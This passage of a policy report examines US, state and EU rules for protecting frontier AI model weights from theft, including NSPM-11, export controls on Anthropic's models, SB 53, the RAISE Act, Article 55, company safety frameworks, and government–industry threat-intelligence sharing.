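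Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which deals with theft more directly. It directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Section 4(c) of the text, The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), places the duty on the agencies, which had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The help on offer may include vetting staff, staging mock attacks, securing data centres and sharing threat intelligence, and companies are free to decline it.

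The memorandum calls for contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The government was thus prepared to use its buying power to keep control of the models it uses, a firmer approach than the partnership it relied on to protect developers' weights.

A week later, the Commerce Department showed how quickly it could impose an order on a single company. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic was ordered to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) also reported, to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. It could not tell which users were foreign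 nationals, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The stated reason was fear of espionage, though not of stolen weights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and understood that the controls were prompted by the discovery of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It called the finding narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. The Commerce Department restored access for a limited group of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

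Mondaq calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, and links it to the department's growing use of "is informed" letters. In such a letter, the department tells one exporter that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The department could presumably send another, and might attach security conditions to the licence. This would regulate weights without a new act of Congress, but crudely, because the rule would come by private letter, with no public standard and almost no time to comply. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over its loss of access, so a court may rule on how far the power extends.

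### Duties on federal agencies and their suppliers

Congress has legislated on AI theft, but has aimed the law at the government and its suppliers. Section 6601 of the defence authorization act for 2026 orders the director of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The full text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The guidance, which developers do not have to follow, must identify weak points in advanced AI and its supply chain, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The director may consult companies "on a voluntary basis" and may publish the guidance in classified form.

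Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the strongest provision on weights in American federal law. It requires the defence secretary to draw up a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys and to make contractors follow it. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), includes model weights, source code, training data and development methods among the things to protect. Requirements must be proportionate to the harm theft or tampering would do. The top tier, for the most capable systems, must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government networks that handle intelligence and military command.

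The secretary must also weigh how much the requirements would slow AI development against the security gained. The act sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due in June 2026. Until the framework exists, section 1513 binds only the secretary, not AI developers. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the requirements will then reach contractors through the Pentagon's procurement rules and its certification scheme.

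The definition leaves room for argument about how much of a developer's business it would apply to. It covers a system that the Pentagon has acquired and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. If the Pentagon buys a commercial model, those components could include the developer's master copy of the weights, so the rules would also protect the file that serves ordinary customers. A newer model that the developer has not sold to the Pentagon would fall outside the definition, even though a foreign intelligence service might want it more.

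A contractual duty also cannot bind a company that the government refuses to buy from. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. If the designation lasts, the best American rule on model weights may not cover Anthropic, whose weights are among the most valuable.

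The act also requires the Pentagon to set a security policy for the AI it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). None of the provisions in that summary requires AI developers in general to secure anything.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies directly to AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

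*California SB 53* (2025), in the text held by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, the seventh of which is the security practices it uses to stop people from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. The clause covers insiders as well as hackers, but it does not qualify the practices with a word such as "reasonable" or "adequate", and the law does not name any attacker that the practices must stop.

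SB 53 therefore sets no minimum level of protection, but it makes the level a company publishes enforceable. A developer breaks the law if it promises SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading spy agencies, and reaches only SL3. A rival that promises SL2 and reaches it has complied, even though its weights are easier to steal. This gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. A developer may also lower its promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

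Another difficulty is that the law does not define "unreleased". The word could cover all weights that the developer has never made public, including those behind Claude or ChatGPT, or only the weights of models that have not yet launched. The narrower reading has some support, because the law requires a transparency report to give "the release date of the frontier model", where "release" evidently means launch. Under that reading, a company's duty to describe how it protects its weights ends when it puts the model on sale. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 used the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights", which clearly covered models both before and after launch.

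The state might not hear about a theft, either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intelligence service that quietly copied the weights would normally cause neither, at least at first. The definition of catastrophic risk is similarly narrow. It includes cyberattacks that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but that part of the definition would not cover a human hacker using a stolen model.

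The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine would be too small to change the developer's choice in the previous section's spending example. Publicity may matter more than the fine. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a company follows its framework, and it protects employees responsible for addressing safety risks who report violations. A security engineer who knows that the company's published controls do not exist can therefore go to the attorney general. However, companies can redact details to protect their cybersecurity, so the public will rarely be able to spot a violation.

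New York's RAISE Act started with stronger text than SB 53. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using SB 53 as a national model in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*. It pointed to the RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature, which required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. A court could have judged whether a company's protections were reasonable.

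Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article, including a loose security standard that had never applied, and substitutes a new article modelled on California's law. The new article repeats California's clause on weights word for word and has the same limit on reporting thefts.

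The two laws still differ in some ways. New York will require a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office may also require more reporting or publication, so it could ask for a fuller account of weight security than California receives, but the act does not clearly let it set a minimum standard for that security.

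Neither law has so far been pre-empted, meaning overridden by a valid federal law that conflicts with it. The administration has tried to override state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of them as pre-empted. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Congress has been less willing to override state laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

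Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, originally barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency and incident reporting, which are the core of both state laws. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Senate draft would also displace state rules, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As of 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. By its own terms, SB 53 also gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

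### The European standard

The European Union already requires some developers to secure their weights. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. An explanatory recital mentions model theft and lists weights among the things to secure. The duty applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, so it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even though they are based in California.

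Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a security standard, so a company that honestly publishes poor practices may breach it while complying with California's SB 53. The obligation has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the obligation began. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about security spending.

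The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, attempts to define "adequate." Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must still comply and show it by other means.

Under the code, a company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and it must take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. To meet the goal, the company must, for example, keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, check the backgrounds of people who could reach them, and have outsiders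 test its defences. These measures are defaults, and the company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives, which makes the code mainly outcome-based.

The named attackers correspond roughly to RAND's SL3, which covers organised criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled staff. Anthropic's position looks awkward because its risk reports exclude "sophisticated insiders", a group it defines broadly, while the code makes no such exception. Anthropic might answer that it addresses many insiders and cannot stop all of them, and the code does not require perfection. The Commission would have to decide whether that is adequate.

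European law covers foreign states only as "other expected threat actors". Whether a company should expect them depends on what it knows, so a warning from an intelligence agency could raise the level of protection the law requires. A developer that had received a credible briefing about a state's plans could hardly leave that state out of its security goal. This links intelligence sharing to security obligations more closely than any American law does, and it gives a cautious company a reason not to ask for a briefing.

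The AI Act generally exempts models that a company uses for research and development before placing them on the market. The code asks signatories to protect a model throughout its life, including during training, but a model that a developer keeps to itself may never come under the act. California's SB 53 plainly covers such a model because it refers to "unreleased" weights. Since the models that developers hold back tend to be their most capable, the European exemption could matter more each year.

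Britain has no equivalent of Article 55. Its government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025.

### Trade secrets, consumers and shareholders

Some general American laws written for other purposes also bear on weights. Under federal trade-secret law, information qualifies for protection only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A developer that left its weights unguarded would face no penalty under this law, but it could lose the right to sue whoever took them. That right is least useful against a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to appear in court.

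Consumer protection law goes a little further. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as claiming security protections that a company lacks. The commission has also treated careless security as unfair in itself, and a federal appeals court accepted that view in 2015 in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. But that case concerned customers' payment details. For stolen weights, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the theft would mostly harm people who had never used the service. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order's demand for reasonable security was too vague to enforce. Any order about weights would face the same objection.

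Securities law has the most immediate effect, at least on Anthropic, which has had to follow the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since listing its shares in November 2026. A listed company must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US attorney general can authorise a delay if the announcement would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The company's annual report must also describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and how its board oversees them.

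For a company whose main product is its models, the loss of the weights would almost certainly be material. If a theft hurt nobody, Anthropic would not have to report it to California but could still have to tell investors. The rule works only if the company detects the theft, and the disclosure goes to shareholders, who may care little about harm to outsiders. Enforcement is also uncertain. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security, after Russian hackers had used its product to enter government networks. A judge dismissed most of the case, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

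The disclosure rules may still improve security indirectly. Directors who must sign a description of the company's cyber risks tend to ask about them, and shareholders can sue the company over a misleading statement. Privately owned developers do not have to make the same regular disclosures.

### Companies' promises and how they change

Outside Europe, most of what a developer must do to protect its weights depends on what it has said it will do. The leading companies have published safety frameworks since 2023. These list dangerous capabilities to test for and the precautions, including security, that a model will need if it has them. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 matches capabilities to RAND's security levels, from about SL2 for models that help with biological weapons to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework calls these levels recommendations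 and notes that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt them too.

OpenAI added a similar condition to its framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections above the rival's. Both clauses are sensible for a company facing competition, since a costly precaution achieves less if competitors skip it, but they also make the promises weaker as competition increases.

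Anthropic's policy shows how a company can loosen a firm commitment. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security for weights. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined ASL-4 in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did state which capabilities would require ASL-4. It had also published a marked-up copy that showed the deletion, so "quietly" is a little unfair.

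Another change that month affected the weights more directly. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders its ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding those who already had access to the systems that process weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the company for relaxing the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic may well have concluded that the original wording was unrealistic, but it made that judgment alone, when the stricter wording would have been most inconvenient.

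Anthropic told Obsolete that it cannot simply rewrite the policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust the company set up to guard its public mission. This process is more demanding than issuing a press release, but everyone involved belongs to Anthropic or to a body it created, and no outside authority can refuse a change.

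SB 53 has made some of these promises enforceable. Anthropic responded in December 2025 by publishing a separate compliance framework for California and saying that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The attorney general can penalise the company for failing to follow the compliance framework, but not simply for falling short of the more ambitious policy. A developer may lawfully drop a promise openly or never make it, but a false claim about the voluntary policy could still be unlawful, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk.

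## Threat intelligence and what governments can tell developers

A developer can rarely tell from its own network records that a foreign intelligence service is interested in it, but a government agency that spies on that service may know months before the first attack. How useful that information is depends on its type and on whether it reaches someone who can act on it.

### Strategic, operational and tactical intelligence

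*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that followed the one on model weights, divides threat intelligence into three commonly used categories.

Strategic intelligence concerns who wants the weights and how badly. For example, an intelligence agency might judge that a foreign service has made one developer's next model a top target for the coming year and assigned a unit to get it.

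Operational intelligence describes a particular campaign and its methods. For example, a report might describe a hacking group that poses as recruiters, sends engineers a coding test containing malware, and looks for people who maintain the servers that run models. The joint advisory on distillation, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, is mostly operational intelligence.

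Tactical intelligence consists of details that a security team can load directly into its software, such as the internet addresses an attacking group uses or the digital signature of the group's malware.

| Kind | Question it answers | Who in the company uses it | Who usually knows most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Which states want our weights, and how badly? | Executives who set the security budget, with their managers and analysts | Governments |
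| Operational | How does this group get in? | Managers and analysts who plan the defences | Governments and large security firms, each in part |
| Tactical | What should we block today? | Staff who monitor the network | Private security firms, with some exceptions |

Private firms are good at tactical intelligence because they have software on millions of customers' computers and often see a malicious address before any agency does. They can also piece together a campaign from the break-ins they investigate. But they seldom learn who ordered it or what the attackers will want next year, because that usually takes intercepted messages or a human source. An agency can also have better tactical data than anyone else if it has broken into the attackers' machines and can see which addresses they are preparing to use.

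The three kinds also go out of date at different speeds. A hacking group can change an address in minutes, but new methods require new tools and training, and a state's aims may last for years. Some intruders leave almost nothing to block. In 2023, American agencies warned of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into critical infrastructure and hid by using the administrative tools already on its victims' systems. A list of bad files is of little use against such a group, so defenders need a description of how it behaves.

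Strategic intelligence, unlike a list of addresses, could correct the kind of mistake that led the misinformed company in the earlier example to spend nothing on extra security. Operational intelligence shows where the money will do the most good. For example, a better email filter will not keep out a group that gets in by bribing contractors.

Developers also have intelligence to offer governments. They can see how hackers use their models to write malware or to research targets, and they know about business plans, such as a new data centre abroad, that would make the weights easier for a foreign intelligence service to reach.

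### Complaints about what the government shares now

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity field between January and March 2025. They approached several dozen federal experts, but some were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. Few of the 17 were current employees of AI developers, so the study gives only limited evidence of what those companies want.

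The interviewees complained that information from the government was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that having so many agency contacts was confusing. One industry expert added that agencies shared too much tactical data, which companies could often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions.

These complaints are plausible, but the study's footnotes cite only one interview date for them, 12 March 2025, so they may come from one or two people. Two of them also seem to conflict, since tactical data is the easiest kind to act on. The likely explanation is that a company can act on a malicious address but may already have it from a supplier, while a warning that states are targeting AI companies may be important but too vague to change anyone's plans. Developers need information that is both new and specific, which is the kind agencies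 are most reluctant to release.

Older sharing schemes also have a discouraging record. In September 2020, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the department had made limited progress in improving information sharing during 2017 and 2018. A 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, covered IT staff in North America and Britain whose organisations used threat intelligence. Only 17 percent named an industry sharing body as their primary source, and between 15 and 18 percent named a government programme. Mitch and colleagues cite both findings as reasons to check that AI developers want a new platform before building one.

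The survey does not show that government warnings are useless, because it covered only companies' primary sources. A company might rely on a commercial supplier every day and still learn of its most serious threat from one government briefing. Most firms in such a survey also face ordinary criminals, whom commercial suppliers know well. A frontier developer has more reason to worry about a few foreign intelligence services, about which suppliers know much less. The figures are better evidence against another general feed of malicious addresses than against a private briefing for a few companies.

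Neither source measured whether organisations that received more information suffered fewer break-ins. More information can make security worse, because a team with too many alerts may miss an important one.

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government for classified and unclassified communication channels and for regular collaboration between frontier developers and the intelligence agencies. Mitch and colleagues recommend starting with a meeting at which developers list the information they need and the agencies say what they can collect or release. Some of that information may not have been collected yet, so they also suggest reviewing how threats to AI developers rank among the government's intelligence priorities. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directed the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American security.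 The agencies could meet that instruction by reporting on the capabilities of China's models, without telling Anthropic or OpenAI who is trying to break into their systems.

### How one warning could travel

The RAND study outlines a proposal in which governments send warnings to developers and developers report their findings back. A hypothetical case shows how this would work.

Suppose the NSA discovers that a foreign hacking group is sending fake job offers to engineers at AI companies. It writes a tear-line, a version of its report that leaves out how it made the discovery. The tear-line includes two web domains, the subject line of the email, the signature of the attached file, and the fact that the group is targeting engineers who run the servers that handle customer requests. The NSA sends it to a lead agency, which passes it to the security teams at four developers.

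All four teams search their email records and computers. Developer A finds that 11 engineers received the message and one opened the file. B finds that its filter stopped every copy. C finds the same file, sent from a third domain that the NSA had not listed. D reports that it found nothing. The lead agency combines the four replies, removes the companies' names and sends the result to the NSA. The NSA then provides more detail to the two developers that the file reached, such as what the group usually does in its first days inside a network.

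Without the warning, A might have treated the infected laptop as a routine infection and wiped it. Now it knows that a foreign state was probably behind the email, so it preserves the evidence and checks whether the engineer's account was used to access the weights. B learns that the messages its filter blocked belong to a campaign that may return by another route. C learns that its rivals are targets too, which suggests that the group wants frontier models in general rather than a particular project of C's. D can block all three domains before the first email arrives.

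The NSA learns of a domain it had missed and finds that the campaign reached three of the four companies. It could not easily have discovered this on its own, because it spies on foreigners and cannot freely search American companies' networks.

D's empty search is useful as well, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the NSA thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the group has got into D's network, and D's search would detect an intrusion 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

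(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. If D never replies, the NSA cannot tell whether D searched at all, and its estimate stays near 30 percent. The quality of the search matters too. If D's search would detect only one intrusion in five, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 26 percent.

If officials take three weeks to approve the tear-line, the group may have moved on to new domains. With only four companies, A's rivals may also guess whose engineer opened the file, even if names are removed. A developer might therefore hesitate to report a break-in that competitors, customers or regulators could trace to it.

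### The channels that exist

American developers already have several places to go for information, though none of them runs the whole loop.

| Channel | What it provides | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Threat intelligence, tests of a company's defences and security guidance | Defence contractors; since June 2026 also a route to other willing AI companies |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, run by the cybersecurity agency CISA | Unclassified reports on incidents and software flaws, without the victims' names; joint exercises | Companies that choose to take part, including AI developers |
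| FBI's InfraGard | Reports on specific threats | People and companies in critical infrastructure |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Member companies' findings about flaws, attackers and dangerous capabilities | The forum's member firms |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI, and help in fixing them | AI developers, software makers and infrastructure operators |

The NSA's centre, founded in 2023, is the closest to the foreign intelligence that developers lack. It was set up for the defence industry, so developers without Pentagon work were peripheral to its work. NSPM-11 widened its role by directing agencies to run their voluntary partnerships with AI companies through it. The partnerships may include technical support like that given to defence contractors, but the government has not said publicly which companies joined or what they received.

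The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year on several grounds, including threat intelligence sharing. An agency could therefore keep exchanging warnings with such a company, but only if it obtained a waiver.

CISA's collaborative is more open. In January 2025, it released a playbook that explains how AI companies can voluntarily report incidents and software flaws (CISA, 2025). Mitch and colleagues suggest extending the playbook to cover signs that attackers leave behind, such as addresses and malware signatures. The collaborative has also run exercises in which AI companies practise responding to an attack. InfraGard serves critical infrastructure, which has no separate category for AI developers. Its reports go to a broad membership, so they are unsuitable for sharing a secret about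 one company's weights.

The information shared through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is the most closely matched to the companies that receive it. In March 2025, its member firms signed an agreement to share information on frontier AI. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, including who might be behind them and how they operate. Companies can use it to warn one another quickly without first persuading an agency to declassify anything. But members can share only what they know, so the agreement will not reveal a spy whom none of them has noticed.

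The newest official channel is Gold Eagle, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws. The White House announced it in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how the group checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and speeds up repairs. These repairs may close some openings that a thief could use to reach the weights, but the developer still would not know who the thief is.

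The government has also promised an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. Companies in a sector use an ISAC to warn each other of threats, and several infrastructure sectors have long had one. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned DHS, the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House cyber office to create the AI-ISAC, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the center had opened.

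Even if the AI-ISAC opens, it may not mainly serve frontier developers. ExecutiveGov describes its purpose as coordinating intelligence on AI threats across critical infrastructure, so its typical user could be a bank or water company worried about hackers who use AI. If developers want a cheaper alternative, Mitch and colleagues suggest a special group for them within the existing ISAC for information technology.

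### The law that protects companies when they share

Reporting a break-in can create legal trouble for a company. Customers might sue over data it disclosed in the report, a regulator might use the report against it, and competitors that exchange information might face an antitrust complaint. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks.

The act covers cyber threat indicators, such as a malicious address or a description of an attacker's method, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks the attack. A company that follows the act's rules is not liable for sharing this information with other companies or the government. Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. Federal agencies must keep the company's reports out of freedom-of-information releases, and regulators cannot use them to punish its lawful activities. In return, the company must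 remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat.

When a developer reports to the government, the protection against lawsuits generally applies only if the report goes through DHS, CISA's parent department. A developer that sent the same report straight to the NSA might lose that protection but would keep most of the others.

The act also leaves gaps for AI companies. A suspicious email clearly counts as a threat indicator, but a suspicion that a foreign intelligence service is befriending an engineer may not. A finding that a model can help design a weapon probably doesn't count either, although the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers such findings. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to state that the act covers AI developers and flaws specific to AI. A clearer law would encourage developers to report, but it would not require agencies to tell them anything.

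As of 5 December 2026, the act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025. It then lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defence bill would extend the act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations support that provision. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November.

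Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the act lapsed, agencies could still warn developers, but developers would report less in return, because a company's lawyers might advise against sharing what its search had found. Industry groups told Congress in July that Gold Eagle also depended on the act.

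DHS used to run a council where companies could discuss threats with officials and one another under legal protection. Its 2026 replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. For developers, this matters most when several of them need to discuss threats together.

### A new center or a single lead agency

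Proposals for better sharing differ mainly in how much new structure they call for. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, would start with existing organizations. It proposes that CISA's collaborative do more for frontier developers and that the Frontier Model Forum act as a point of contact, so that agencies need not approach each member separately. An AI-ISAC could come later. CSET also points out that an agency that cannot release its intelligence can still teach developers what it has learned from protecting its own secret sites. That advice reveals no source, and developers can use it without knowing which country is after their weights.

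Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). It would be a permanent body where officials and company staff with security clearances combine classified intelligence with what developers see. She bases the idea on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several agencies. The center would have secure computers, run classified tests of models and give companies a regular route for reporting suspicious behaviour.

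Hersman's plan is meant to address the companies' fears. The center could not give officials a company's information to use in punishing it, and companies that reported in good faith would have some protection from liability. They would supply evidence of foreign targeting and patterns of dangerous use, but not identifiable user records or trade secrets. The center would have no role in spying or law enforcement, and companies would help run it. These limits have mattered more since June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A company that has received such an order may wonder whether its next report will lead to another.

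The center would be less clearly suited to dealing with the theft of weights. Hersman wants it to begin with biological threats because she thinks organisations for sharing cyber threats are already more developed. The center would focus mainly on people who misuse models, with attacks on developers as one topic among several. It could still handle secrets that Gold Eagle and the Frontier Model Forum cannot, but a developer worried about spies might have to wait while the center addresses other threats.

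One objection to another center is that interviewees already complained of having too many contacts. New bodies keep appearing anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that in August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, for confidential reports of AI security failures. Existing bodies can also lose support. The government has withdrawn part of its funding from the ISAC that serves states and local governments, according to SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance*. A developer that spends months building trust with one body may have to start again with another.

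Hersman replies that the center would fill a gap by handling the exchange of classified information and would leave other work to existing bodies. Mitch and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, making one existing agency the developers' main contact. If six agencies each deal separately with five developers, they have 30 relationships to maintain. If everything goes through a seventh agency, there are 11, one for each of the other agencies and each developer. Each developer then has a single agency to contact, and the lead agency can notice when two others are about to send contradictory warnings. But every message takes an extra step, and a slow or understaffed lead agency would be a serious problem.

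Choosing the agency is harder than agreeing on the principle. The NSA has the best intelligence on foreign hackers, but it is habitually secretive, and under the 2015 act companies' reports go to DHS. CISA fits the act better because it is part of DHS, and it is used to working openly with companies, but it depends on other agencies for most foreign intelligence. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests the developers' models and knows their staff, but it is not an intelligence agency. One workable arrangement would be for the NSA to write the warnings and CISA to receive the replies, provided that developers dealt with a single joint team.

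NSPM-11 favours the NSA's centre but does not put it in charge. It assigns the partnerships to four officials, the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA, and does not mention CISA or the FBI in that passage. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". An official lead agency would need more authority than that, because otherwise the other agencies could keep contacting developers themselves and the lead would be just one more agency for developers to deal with.

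## Classified threat material and the ways to share it

Whichever agency deals with the developers will often know more than it is allowed to tell them. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that private companies "need to be wary" of foreign espionage. Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capability. A security chief at OpenAI or Anthropic could have said the same without access to classified intelligence. The facts that would change the chief's plans, such as which foreign intelligence service is active and whom it has approached, are usually classified.

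### Why the most useful facts are secret

American agencies classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The main danger with threat reports is that a foreign intelligence service will read a warning and work out how the agency got the information.

The more specific a warning is, the more it helps the company and the more it reveals about its source. Suppose 300 officers in a foreign intelligence service know that the service is interested in American AI companies. If the service sees a warning that says only this, its security staff learn almost nothing about where the information came from. But if only four officers know that a colleague met a certain engineer in Vienna in May, a warning that mentions the meeting narrows the search for a leak to those four.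 If one of them is the agency's informant, that person may go to prison or die. If the fact came from a tapped phone, the service changes its phones and the agency loses every later warning from that source.

Agencies apply two tests before they show anyone a classified report. The reader must have a security clearance, which means the government has investigated them and decided to trust them with secrets up to a certain level. The reader must also have a "need to know", which means their work requires the information in the report. Even a top secret clearance therefore does not give someone access to every classified report. Reports from the most sensitive sources also have their own lists of permitted readers.

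### Clearing a person or a company

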